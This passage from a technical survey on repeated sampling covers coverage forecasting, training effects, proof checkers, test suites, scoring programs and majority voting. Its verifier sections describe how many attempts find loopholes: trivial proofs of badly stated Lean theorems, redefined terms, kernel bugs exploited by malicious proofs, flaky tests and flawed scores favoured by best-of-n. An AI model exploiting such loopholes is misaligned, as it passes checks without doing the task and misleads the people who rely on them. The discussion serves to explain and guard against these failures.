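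Levi found that a model in which problems differ in difficulty fits the coverage curves of Brown and colleagues well, as does a model in which attempts are correlated, for large *k*. The curves therefore don't show which model is right. Unequal difficulty is the better explanation for these data because Brown and colleagues drew every attempt separately from the same prompt, so one failure on a given problem has no effect on the next attempt. Levi presents the correlated model only as an "effective description".

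Schaeffer and colleagues also plotted individual problems and reported the expected exponential fall, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. They calculated each problem's coverage at every *k* from a single count of successes, using a formula that gives a nearly exponential curve whatever the count. Kazdan and colleagues prove that if some attempts succeeded and some failed, a problem's estimate at one value of *k* determines its estimates at the others. Checking whether the attempts are independent would require looking at the order of successes and failures.

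Attempts depend on each other when a model is given its earlier ones, for example when it repairs a program after a failed test. The derivation above and the forecasts below do not cover that case.

### Forecasting coverage from few attempts

If coverage followed a known curve, we could use a few dozen attempts per problem to predict coverage after thousands. The simplest method is to measure coverage at small *k*, fit a curve and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues object that ordinary regression assumes independent errors of equal variance, but the points on the curve have correlated errors because they come from the same attempts, and some points are much noisier than others. They add that the benchmark may not follow a power law at all, or may follow one only at values of *k* beyond the data.

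To see how much this last problem can matter, suppose the unsolved share is 0.9/*k* + 0.1/*k*^0.2. Between 1 and 10 attempts, it falls from 100% to 15%, mostly because of the first term. A power law through those two points predicts that 0.4% of problems will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 2.6%, nearly all of it from the second term, which was hard to see at the start.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of difficulty and calculate coverage from it. Many hard problems have no successes in the sample, so their exact success rates are unknown. The method groups these problems in one bin that runs from 0 to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts. It then fits a smooth distribution that puts about the observed share of problems in each bin, and applies the integral for *F*(*k*) to that distribution.

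On artificial data with a known exponent, this method cut the relative error in the exponent about tenfold compared with ordinary curve fitting, or equivalently, needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts for the same accuracy. The evidence from real models is weaker. With all the Pythia attempts on MATH, the two methods gave similar exponents, which shows that they agree when data are plentiful but not which is better when data are scarce.

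Kazdan and colleagues found that the binned method puts too much weight on very hard problems and so underestimates coverage at large *k*. They also criticise its rule for setting the highest possible success rate, which it borrows from a different distribution. Their replacement skips the bins. If success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters *r* and *s*, the probability of *c* successes in *n* attempts at a problem is

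$$\Pr(c \text{ successes}) = \binom{n}{c}\frac{B(c+r,\;n-c+s)}{B(r,s)}$$

where *B* is the beta function. This is the beta-binomial distribution, and it handles a count of zero without special treatment. The method chooses the *r* and *s* that make the observed counts most likely, then forecasts

$$\text{coverage}(k) = 1 - \frac{B(r,\;s+k)}{B(r,s)}$$

For large *k*, the failure rate falls as *k*⁻ʳ, so *r* corresponds to β. As a rough example, *r* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.81 give an average success rate of 27%. Predicted coverage is then 59% at 10 attempts and 95% at 10,000. This is close to the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, where coverage was 61% at 10 attempts and eventually reached 98%.

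The new method also divides its attempts unevenly among problems. Each attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. For large *k*, coverage hardly depends on whether an easy problem has a success rate of 25% or 75%. Kazdan and colleagues derive a formula for allocating attempts with a simpler estimator. If the true success rates were known, this formula would give the most attempts to problems with a success rate of about 1/(2*k*), or 1 in 2,000 when forecasting coverage at *k* = 1,000.

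They tested the forecasts against recorded sets of 10,000 attempts per problem. On MATH, their method had the lowest error for almost every number of attempts and sampling budget they tried. An artificial test with 64 problems suggests where the improvement comes from. Each method used 256 attempts in total to forecast coverage at 1,000 attempts.

| Method | Attempts spread evenly | Attempts focused on hard problems |
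|---|---|---|
| Binned distribution | 17 points | 5 points |
| Beta-binomial | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

The figures are root-mean-square errors in percentage points. Most of the gain came from the better fit rather than the choice of problems. But the comparison favours the beta-binomial, because the success rates in the test came from a uniform distribution, a special case of the beta distribution.

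The comparison with curve fitting also has a flaw. The regression, as Kazdan and colleagues write it, fits a straight line to ln coverage against ln *k*. They report that its forecasts often exceeded 100% and had to be capped there. Brown and colleagues' formula can't exceed 100% when *a* is negative, so those failures are weak evidence against that formula.

The advantage over curve fitting seems less certain in later work. Iyengar also fits beta-binomial distributions and, in some versions, allows for a group of problems with no chance of success. This method forecasts better than power-law fitting in some settings where an imperfect verifier limits success, but not for coverage alone.

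No method can remove the uncertainty about problems with no successes. A beta distribution without a separate group of problems whose success rate is zero always predicts that coverage will approach 100%. In the example where half of the problems are impossible, spreading attempts evenly made the forecast too high, while focusing on the unsolved problems brought it quickly towards the true value at 1,000 attempts. Even then, a long run of failures only puts an upper limit on a problem's success rate. The recorded data can't resolve rates below about 1 in 10,000, and Kazdan and colleagues tested forecasts only up to about 1,000 attempts. They warn that leading labs may need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts.

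### How training changes the tail

A forecast applies to only one set of weights, because further training can change the number of very hard problems and therefore the exponent. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) studies this effect in a model simple enough to solve with algebra. The model makes a numerical prediction for each problem, and an attempt succeeds if a random draw around the true average lands close enough to that prediction. Some problems have much noisier draws than others, which makes them intrinsically harder.

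The failure rate is then the sum of two power laws. One has a fixed exponent that depends on how common very noisy problems are. The other comes from the model's own errors, and its exponent grows as training reduces them. The term with the smaller exponent dominates at large *k*, so training makes coverage climb more steeply until only the problems' intrinsic difficulty limits the slope. After that, more training still reduces failures by a constant factor but no longer steepens the curve.

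Levi also tested the idea on GSM8K by training a small language model on 10 to 6,309 worked solutions from a larger one. With more solutions, the slope rose and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. This is encouraging but limited support, because the theory covers a linear model that outputs a single number, and it treats intrinsic difficulty as fixed for the task. Levi acknowledges that a stronger language model may make the task simpler and so raise the limit on the slope.

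Reinforcement learning can flatten the curve instead. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix software issues and measured the slope on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark. Training with Dr. GRPO, a common method, reduced the slope from 0.39 to 0.34. At those slopes, ten times as many attempts cut −ln coverage by 59% before training and 54% after.

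The cause lies in which problems drive the learning. Dr. GRPO learns most from problems that the model solves about half the time, and nothing from a problem with no successes to reward. If most problems are harder than that, the easier ones among them improve faster and the hardest fall behind. Decugis and colleagues describe the change in terms of the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

$$\text{log-odds after} \approx \Lambda + \nu \times \text{log-odds before}$$

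plus random variation between problems. The shift Λ helps every problem equally and, for very hard problems, works like multiplying the number of attempts by e^Λ. The stretch ν changes the slope, dividing it by roughly ν. A value above 1 means that easier problems gained more. For Dr. GRPO, the fitted value was 1.23, close to the 1.19 that their theory predicted from the training method and the model's success rates.

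A model with a flatter slope can still have better coverage at ordinary numbers of attempts, because the shift raises the whole curve. The flatter slope outweighs the shift only at large *k*. In a simulation by Decugis and colleagues, the coverage of the model trained with Dr. GRPO eventually fell below that of the original. Two other training methods they tried, which give more weight to hard problems, kept the slope on SWE-bench Verified at 0.37 and 0.39, so whether reinforcement learning flattens the slope depends on how the training weights problems.

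## Programs as verifiers: proof checkers, tests and scoring functions

For some problems, ordinary software called a programmatic verifier can pick out the correct attempt without an answer key or a second model. The main kinds are proof checkers, test suites and scoring programs. Each checks something slightly narrower than correctness, and the difference matters more as the number of attempts grows.

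### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong attempt, which means its false positive rate (the probability that it accepts a wrong attempt) is zero. It is complete if it never rejects a correct attempt, which means its true positive rate (the probability that it accepts a correct attempt) is 100%. A perfect verifier is both. Neither property is very useful alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

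Rejecting correct attempts usually just means that more attempts are necessary. Suppose one attempt in 100 is correct, and a sound verifier rejects half of the correct ones at random. An attempt is then both correct and accepted 0.5% of the time instead of 1%, so a 90% chance of success takes 460 attempts instead of 230. If *p* is the chance that an attempt is correct and *t* is the true positive rate, then

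$$\text{success}(k) = 1 - (1 - t\,p)^k$$

This still approaches 100% as *k* grows, unless *t* is zero, which could happen if the verifier requires an output format that the model never uses.

More attempts can't make up for a verifier that accepts wrong ones. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts all of those but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts about 100 correct ones and 99 wrong ones, so an attempt picked at random from the accepted ones is right about half the time. A million attempts would give a hundred times as many accepted attempts, but about half of them would still be wrong. The share of accepted attempts that are correct is the precision ceiling, and it limits success however many attempts the model makes. Raising it takes new information, such as another test or a person who reads the code.

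### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its users write a statement in formal notation and then a proof, in which every step must follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks each step. The check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof, so a language model can guess freely. But Lean also rejects correct arguments that are written in English or skip a step, so a model has to spell out far more than a human reader would need.

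The kernel cannot check that the formal statement is the one its author had in mind. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk" and leave it to humans. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean accepts some false versions of Fermat's Last Theorem as well-formed statements. One version says that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. This is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean will reject every attempt to prove it.

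That mistake wastes attempts but does little other harm. A true statement that is much easier to prove than the intended one would be worse. Suppose the author remembers to exclude zero but writes "for some *n*" instead of "for all *n*". A proof for *n* = 4, which Fermat himself found, would then be enough, and Lean would correctly accept it as a proof of the statement as written. A model sampled many times would probably find this proof long before it found one of the full theorem, so repeated sampling tends to find loopholes in badly written statements.

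The same thing can happen when a task leaves part of the statement blank. Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes a task in which the solver must determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by filling in a blank and proving that the hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. The task's author expects "true" or "false", but a solver can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself.

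A malicious or careless solver can also change what the terms in a statement mean. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can give the name "TheRiemannHypothesis" to a different statement, or redefine the natural numbers so that a trivial claim looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's manual recommends the tool comparator for high-risk cases, including proofs from "unaligned AI". Someone first writes the statement, without a proof, in a trusted file, and comparator checks the submitted proof against that file. This works best for famous theorems already stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library, because its maintainers have checked those statements by hand.

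The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's release notes reported a fix for a bug that let a malicious program prove any statement, even with comparator. Nanoda, a separately written checker, did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a different bug in nanoda. Lean's notes on another fix describe a bogus proof that both Lean and nanoda accepted. An honest proof is very unlikely to trigger such a bug, but the risk is greater when a capable model makes many attempts and is judged only on whether the checker accepts one.

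### Machine proofs too long to read

In 2026 proof checkers made it possible to use machine-written proofs that no human could read in full. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. It has 13 million lines of Lean and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each theorem had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody could check them, the proof would contain about 30 errors in unknown places. Human review is slow even for a far shorter proof. Several mathematicians worked for two months on the one Andrew Wiles presented in 1993 before one of them found a critical gap.

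Checking also let the agents build on each other's work. The project split the theorem into smaller statements and kept each statement and its proof in separate files. Once Lean had accepted a proof, any agent could use the result without reading the proof. Anthropic's first attempts failed, but they supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate.

Those failures also show that a large project needs more than a checker. The agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform, says that people and agents on it share one tree of linked statements. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but the agents needed the tree to see which lemmas the theorem still required.

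*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long. No researcher steered them and they did not use Prove2Me, but they started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements needed, and 47 lemmas from the first proof. A grader checked each proof that agents submitted to the shared code.

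Neither run is evidence for independent sampling, because the agents divided up the work, shared notes and reused each other's results. In independent sampling, each agent would have had to prove the whole theorem alone.

Both runs had the advantage of a short, well-known statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* adds that the first proof contains no unproved placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator confirmed that the proof's statement matches the one in Mathlib. Someone who trusts Lean and that statement can skip reading the 13 million lines but needs a computer that can process them. Buzzard reported on Xena that his machine quickly ran out of memory, and that he could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

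Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger project, a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce the complete Lean proof, which is about 43.1 million lines long.

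Here the checking also improved the mathematics. Translating the articles into Lean exposed many small mistakes, including misprints and missing assumptions, and 34 noteworthy points where the team had to depart from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found an issue in a published argument for the theorem and took a different approach.

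Understanding what this proof establishes takes more work than it does for Fermat's theorem, because Mathlib doesn't yet define most of the exceptional groups on the list. Buzzard says the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of those groups. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against a definition that accidentally describes the wrong group, because that mistake would leave the real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. It is weaker evidence against definitions that are too broad, since a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

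Lean code sometimes proves less than the paper it comes with. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one of these, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the Lean code checks only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code checks the main theorem.

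### Test suites

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It guarantees the program's behaviour on those inputs and no others. Here is a function that is supposed to report whether a year is a leap year:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The leap-year function correctly returns true for 2024 and 2000 and false for 2023, and it would pass a test for every year from 1901 to 2099. But it also returns true for 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

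Here 199 tests miss the mistake and one test for 1900 catches it, so the choice of tests matters more than their number. Sampling more programs would not help, because this function and a correct one both pass the 199 tests. The HumanEval+ benchmark exists because functions with similar faults passed the original HumanEval tests.

Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found this in the tests they used to measure coverage on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems. The dataset includes known correct Python solutions for 122 of its test problems. On 35 of those (29%), at least one such solution failed the tests.

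The dataset's tests can reject correct programs for two reasons. First, some problems have several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. Second, the dataset's creators generated many tests by altering existing ones, and some of the altered inputs break the problem's own rules, for example by using zero where the description promises a positive number. Correct programs can handle these invalid inputs differently. The tests are still more thorough than those of earlier benchmarks and let fewer wrong programs through.

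On these problems, a model has to write a correct program that also happens to produce the tests' expected outputs, and it cannot see all of the tests. More attempts can overcome this if some correct programs pass. Even so, measured coverage on CodeContests is probably lower than true coverage at any given number of attempts.

Brown and colleagues found a different fault in SWE-bench Lite, the set of real software issues, where running the tests repeatedly on the same code gave inconsistent results for 11.3% of the issues. Sometimes even the official fix failed. Two of the issues involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The official fixes put the items in order and pass reliably. Some of the model's fixes leave the items unordered and pass only when they happen to come out in the expected order.

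Inconsistent tests are a particular problem for repeated sampling because each attempt is another chance for a faulty fix to pass. If a faulty fix passes one run in ten and the model writes it every time, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes. Rerunning the same tests can correct this, unlike the leap-year mistake. If the runs are independent, requiring a fix to pass five times in a row cuts a faulty fix's chance of acceptance from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. Brown and colleagues got similar results when they left out the issues with inconsistent tests, so lucky passes don't explain the rise in coverage from 15.9% to 56%.

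### Scoring programs

A scoring program returns a number instead of a yes or no, which is useful when solutions vary in quality. The program can compute the score correctly even when the score doesn't measure what the user wants.

Suppose a model plans delivery routes and a program gives shorter routes better scores. Three customers live 2, 5 and 9 kilometres from the depot along a straight road. Serving all three and returning takes 18 kilometres. A route that leaves out the furthest customer takes only 10, so it scores better. The program measured both routes correctly, but its developer forgot to require that the van visit everyone. Adding that requirement closes the loophole, but if the company wants early deliveries, the shortest route could still be a poor choice in heavy traffic.

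With a flawed score, more attempts can make the result worse. The usual procedure, best-of-n, draws *n* attempts and submits the one with the best score. Suppose one route in 1,000 skips a customer, and every such route scores better than all the complete ones. Best-of-n then submits a faulty route 1% of the time with 10 attempts and 63% of the time with 1,000. When a test suite lets some wrong programs through, the proportion of wrong programs among those accepted stays the same as attempts increase, whereas picking the best score favours attempts that exploit the flaw.

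Sometimes the score is itself the goal. If the task is to pack as many circles as possible into a square, a program can check that none overlap and count them, and a higher count is a better answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the better ones, depends on scores of this kind.

### When no tests come with the problem

Bug reports rarely include a test that would confirm the fix, but the model can write one. In *CodeMonkeys*, Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this and evaluated it on SWE-bench Verified, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the main model.

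For each issue, a cheaper model first reads all the project's Python files outside the test folders and picks out the relevant ones. Claude then writes a short test script that tries to reproduce the reported bug. The script should report a failure on the original code and a success once the bug is fixed. Claude writes an edit to the project, runs the script with and without the edit, and revises either one. It may need to revise the script because a script that always reports a failure would reject even a correct edit. Ten separate runs give ten edits and ten tests.

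The system then runs all ten tests on all ten edits and keeps the three edits that pass the most tests. Finally, Claude writes new tests meant to distinguish between those three and uses the results to choose one edit to submit. That edit counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's own tests, which are hidden from the system.

At least one of the ten edits was correct for 69.8% of the issues, but the final score was 57.4%, so for 12.4% of the issues the system had a correct edit and submitted a different one. Ehrlich and colleagues also tried simpler ways to choose from the same edits. The last column of this table shows each score divided by the coverage of 69.8%.

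| How the edit was chosen | Issues solved | Selection, given a correct edit |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 45.8% | 66% |
| Claude compares all ten edits | 52.0% | 74% |
| Most model-written tests passed | 53.0% | 76% |
| Claude compares the top three by tests | 55.6% | 80% |
| Claude also writes new tests for the top three | 57.4% | 82% |

Tests and judgement worked better together than either alone. The full method recovered about half the difference between random and perfect selection, and selection accounted for only about 6% of the system's total cost.

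Model-written tests are ordinary programs, but they can repeat the model's misunderstandings. In the earlier problem of finding the second-largest distinct number in a list, a model that overlooks the word "distinct" may write a function that returns 5 for [5, 5, 4] and a test that expects 5. The function passes the test, but both are wrong because the correct answer is 4. Running every test on every edit helps if most of the other runs read the problem correctly. If most of them made the same mistake, the correct edit fails most of the tests and is not chosen.

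Ehrlich and colleagues also used the final stage to choose among five edits per issue, one from their own system and one from each of the four systems then at the top of the benchmark's leaderboard. Coverage rose to 80.8%, and the selected edits solved 66.2% of the issues, compared with 62.8% for the best single system. The final stage again picked a correct edit on about 82% of the issues where one was available. But picking at random would have been right on 75% of those issues, so selection added much less than it had with the ten edits from a single system.

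## Majority voting and its limit

When a problem comes without tests or a proof checker, the simplest way to choose among the attempts is to submit the final answer that occurs most often. This is called majority voting, although the winner only needs more votes than any other answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it for models that reason step by step, under the name self-consistency. If *n* attempts end in the answers *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the vote submits

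$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

which is the answer *a* with the highest count.

In one example from Wang and colleagues, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the model has to work out how far he rode between the stops. Google's PaLM-540B answered 40 miles at temperature 0 because it left out the last 15 miles. Two sampled attempts reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other first worked out that the second stop was at mile 45. Voting relies on correct attempts reaching the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while mistaken attempts tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K, a vote among 40 attempts raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 attempts, which usually give most of the gain.

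Majority voting needs no verifier to judge whether each attempt is right, but software must be able to tell when two answers match. If the counting program treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, it splits their votes and a wrong answer may win. Two correct programs or two good essays almost never match word for word, so counting identical texts doesn't work for them.

### What a very large vote converges on

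For a given problem, the probability of a final answer is the total probability of all the texts that end in it. As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the vote converges on the model's most common answer. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves this using Hoeffding's inequality. If the most common answer is ahead of a rival by δ in probability, the chance that the rival ties or beats it after *n* attempts is at most e^(−*n*δ²/2).

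Whether majority voting helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 30%. In the first case below, one wrong answer has a probability of 40%, and the remaining 30% is spread over answers that never repeat. In the second, seven wrong answers have a probability of 10% each.

| Attempts in the vote | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
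| Vote is right, one wrong answer at 40% | 30% | 35% | 11% | 0.007% |
| Vote is right, seven wrong answers at 10% | 30% | 57% | 99.7% | practically 100% |
| At least one attempt is right, either case | 30% | 97% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

Coverage is the same in both cases, but a large vote almost always fails in the first and almost always succeeds in the second. A vote of ten helps slightly even in the first case, because ten attempts are enough to filter out the scattered mistakes but too few to reliably separate 30% from 40%.

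As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the vote over a whole benchmark converges to the share of problems on which the most common answer is right, but it doesn't have to rise steadily towards that value. According to *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026), Lingjiao Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that accuracy can rise and then fall on a mixture of easy and hard problems. This happens if the vote settles quickly on the right answer to the easy problems and more slowly on a wrong answer to the hard ones.

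*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting raises or lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Compared with a single attempt, voting among 64 attempts lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on other questions were larger than these losses. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 points on a question that the model gets right 10% of the time, but can raise it by up to 60 points on one where the right answer is the most common at 40%.

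The finding that voting lowers accuracy on most questions is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts any loss, however small, and these models' most common answer was wrong on most of the questions anyway. Multiple-choice questions also make voting less effective, because the wrong answers are split among only a few options.

Bahuguna also tried using agreement to decide when a small vote was enough. If at least six of eight attempts agreed, the system submitted their answer; otherwise, it took the full vote of 64. This used about a third fewer attempts but did not improve accuracy. Even on the questions with the most agreement, the leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Wang and colleagues had found that agreement was closely correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, but it seems to be a poor guide on questions that are mostly too hard for the model.

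### Coverage rises and selection stalls

Brown and colleagues tested how much of the growth in coverage a system could use without an answer key. They took the 10,000 attempts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had made at each of 128 MATH problems and compared three ways to choose an answer. The first was a majority vote. The second chose the answer from the attempt that scored highest under a reward model, which is a model trained to score outputs. The third was a vote weighted by each attempt's reward score. For each number of attempts, they averaged the results over 100 random subsets of that size.

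| | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 82.9% | 98.44% |
| Accuracy of the selection method that gained most | 40.50% | 41.41% |

Making a hundred times as many attempts produced a correct answer to about 20 more of the 128 problems, but the most any selection method gained was about one problem. Selection was still useful, since a single attempt is right only 27% of the time on these problems, but all three selection methods had levelled off by about 100 attempts.

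The theory predicts this result for the vote, because a right answer that first appears after 5,000 attempts has no realistic chance of becoming the most common one. The reward model could in principle have picked out that single attempt, so its failure is evidence about that particular model, a small one from 2024, rather than about scoring in general.

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Yong Yi Bay and Kathleen Yearick call the difference between coverage and selection accuracy the "identifiability gap". They derive the limit on voting from the law of large numbers, and show that if the most common answer to a problem is wrong but the right one has some chance of appearing, the vote's accuracy on that problem falls toward zero as samples increase, while coverage rises toward 100%. Both results assume only that a fixed model keeps drawing from the same distribution and that one answer is strictly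 the most common.

Bay and Yearick measured the gap between coverage and majority-vote accuracy using attempts recorded by Brown and colleagues. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 100% coverage, while the vote levelled off at 87%. They also analysed 256 attempts by a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at each of 500 MATH problems. Coverage reached 88%, but the vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. The right answer received more than half the votes on only 20% of the problems, so most of the problems the vote got right were ones where the model was usually wrong but its wrong answers were scattered.

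These measurements support the claim that extra attempts stop improving a majority vote. They give less support to the paper's title, because both average curves level off rather than fall.

### A separate limit on measuring accuracy

Bay and Yearick derive a second limit, which is easy to confuse with the first. It concerns how precisely a benchmark measures a model's average accuracy, and has nothing to do with choosing an answer. Two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, simply because some problems are harder than others. If ρ is the correlation between their results, *n* attempts at one problem carry as much information about average accuracy as

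$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

attempts at separate problems. This can never exceed 1/ρ. The formula comes from survey statistics, where interviewing ten people from one household reveals less about a country than interviewing ten people from different households.

The correlation ρ, measured on recorded GSM8K and MATH attempts, was between 0.41 and 0.61. At ρ = 0.5, ten attempts at one problem give as much information as 1.8 attempts at separate problems, and 10,000 give as much as 2.0. Adding problems is therefore a better way than adding attempts to estimate how well a model does on problems of this kind. The limit doesn't apply to estimates of the model's accuracy on these particular problems, which keep getting more precise with more attempts.

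Majority voting levelled off because the most common answers were often wrong, not because attempts at the same problem were correlated. When Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions on the same problems, the remaining correlation within a problem was about 0.0007, so the attempts were practically independent.

They recommend making a model's answers more varied, for instance with a higher temperature or different prompts, but they have not tested whether this raises the limit of majority voting. It may not. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that any new chance of a right answer improves coverage, but a vote improves only if the right answer becomes more common than every other answer. More variety could just as well make the right answer rank lower.

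### Where voting does well

Voting can beat more elaborate methods when the model is strong and its wrong answers differ from one another. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, tested gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. With five attempts per problem, the vote was right 85.4% of the time and coverage was 91.0%. The best other selection method reached 82.9%, in a comparison that included reward models and a language model acting as judge. They estimated from at least 80 attempts per problem that an infinitely large vote would score 90.0%. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) also reports that voting outperformed several more complex methods on MATH, AIME and GPQA.

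A system can stop voting as soon as one answer is clearly ahead. After each attempt, Komiyama and colleagues estimate how strongly the votes so far indicate that the leading answer would win an infinite vote. On 500 MATH problems, stopping this way after an average of three attempts was as accurate as always using ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed 100. Stopping early reduces the number of attempts but doesn't raise the maximum accuracy that voting can reach.

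### Voting at every step

The strongest case for voting comes from applying it to small steps of a long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would have practically no chance of completing it, so a vote among complete solutions would not help.

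The MAKER system makes a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini for each vote on each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER discards replies that are too long or badly formatted, and keeps sampling until one reply is three votes ahead of every other. It then passes the winning position to the next step. It made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

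If each vote is right with probability *p* and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the chance of completing *s* steps is

$$P(\text{all steps right}) = \left[1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right]^{-s}$$

This assumes the worst case, in which all wrong votes for a step agree with each other. For the 20-disk puzzle, it gives:

| Lead required | 1 vote | 2 votes | 3 votes | 4 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
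| 1% of votes wrong | practically 0 | practically 0 | 34% | 99% |
| 0.1% of votes wrong | practically 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

When 1% of votes are wrong, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes an error at a given step about 99 times less likely. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the total compute grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

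The method works only if the steps are small enough that the model is likely to produce the correct one, and no wrong step is more likely. Errors must also be mostly independent, instead of concentrated on particular steps. Meyerson and colleagues checked for independence by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, some steps were still much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 votes before the right move was three ahead. The task was also unusually convenient, because the researchers supplied the strategy and already knew how to divide the work into steps. A short conventional program can solve the puzzle too. The result shows that a model can reliably follow a plan it is given, but it doesn't test whether a model can find one.

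Voting can fail when the conditions don't hold, as Pushkin and Abbé (2026) show in *LEAD*. They used the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places, and again supplied the strategy. With 11 pieces on each side, voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76%. The rate fell to 16% with 12 pieces on each side and to zero with 13, although the puzzle with 13 takes only 195 moves. On a few hard steps, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time and kept making the same mistake, so adding votes reinforced the mistake.

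Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to ask the model for the next eight moves instead of one when the votes on a step disagree. Some of these sequences start from the current position and others from the one before it, and the system then votes on the move they give for the current step. Looking ahead sometimes exposes a mistake that the model misses when it predicts a single move. With this change, o4-mini solved the 13-piece puzzle in 76% of runs. They also found that different models struggle with largely different steps, so a vote among several models might correct some of the errors that one model keeps making.

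## Learned verifiers and best-of-n selection

A learned verifier scores each attempt, and best-of-n selection submits the one with the highest score. Unlike a majority vote, this can pick out a right answer that appears only once. However, the scores contain errors, and the highest of many scores is likely to be too high.

### Scoring a whole solution

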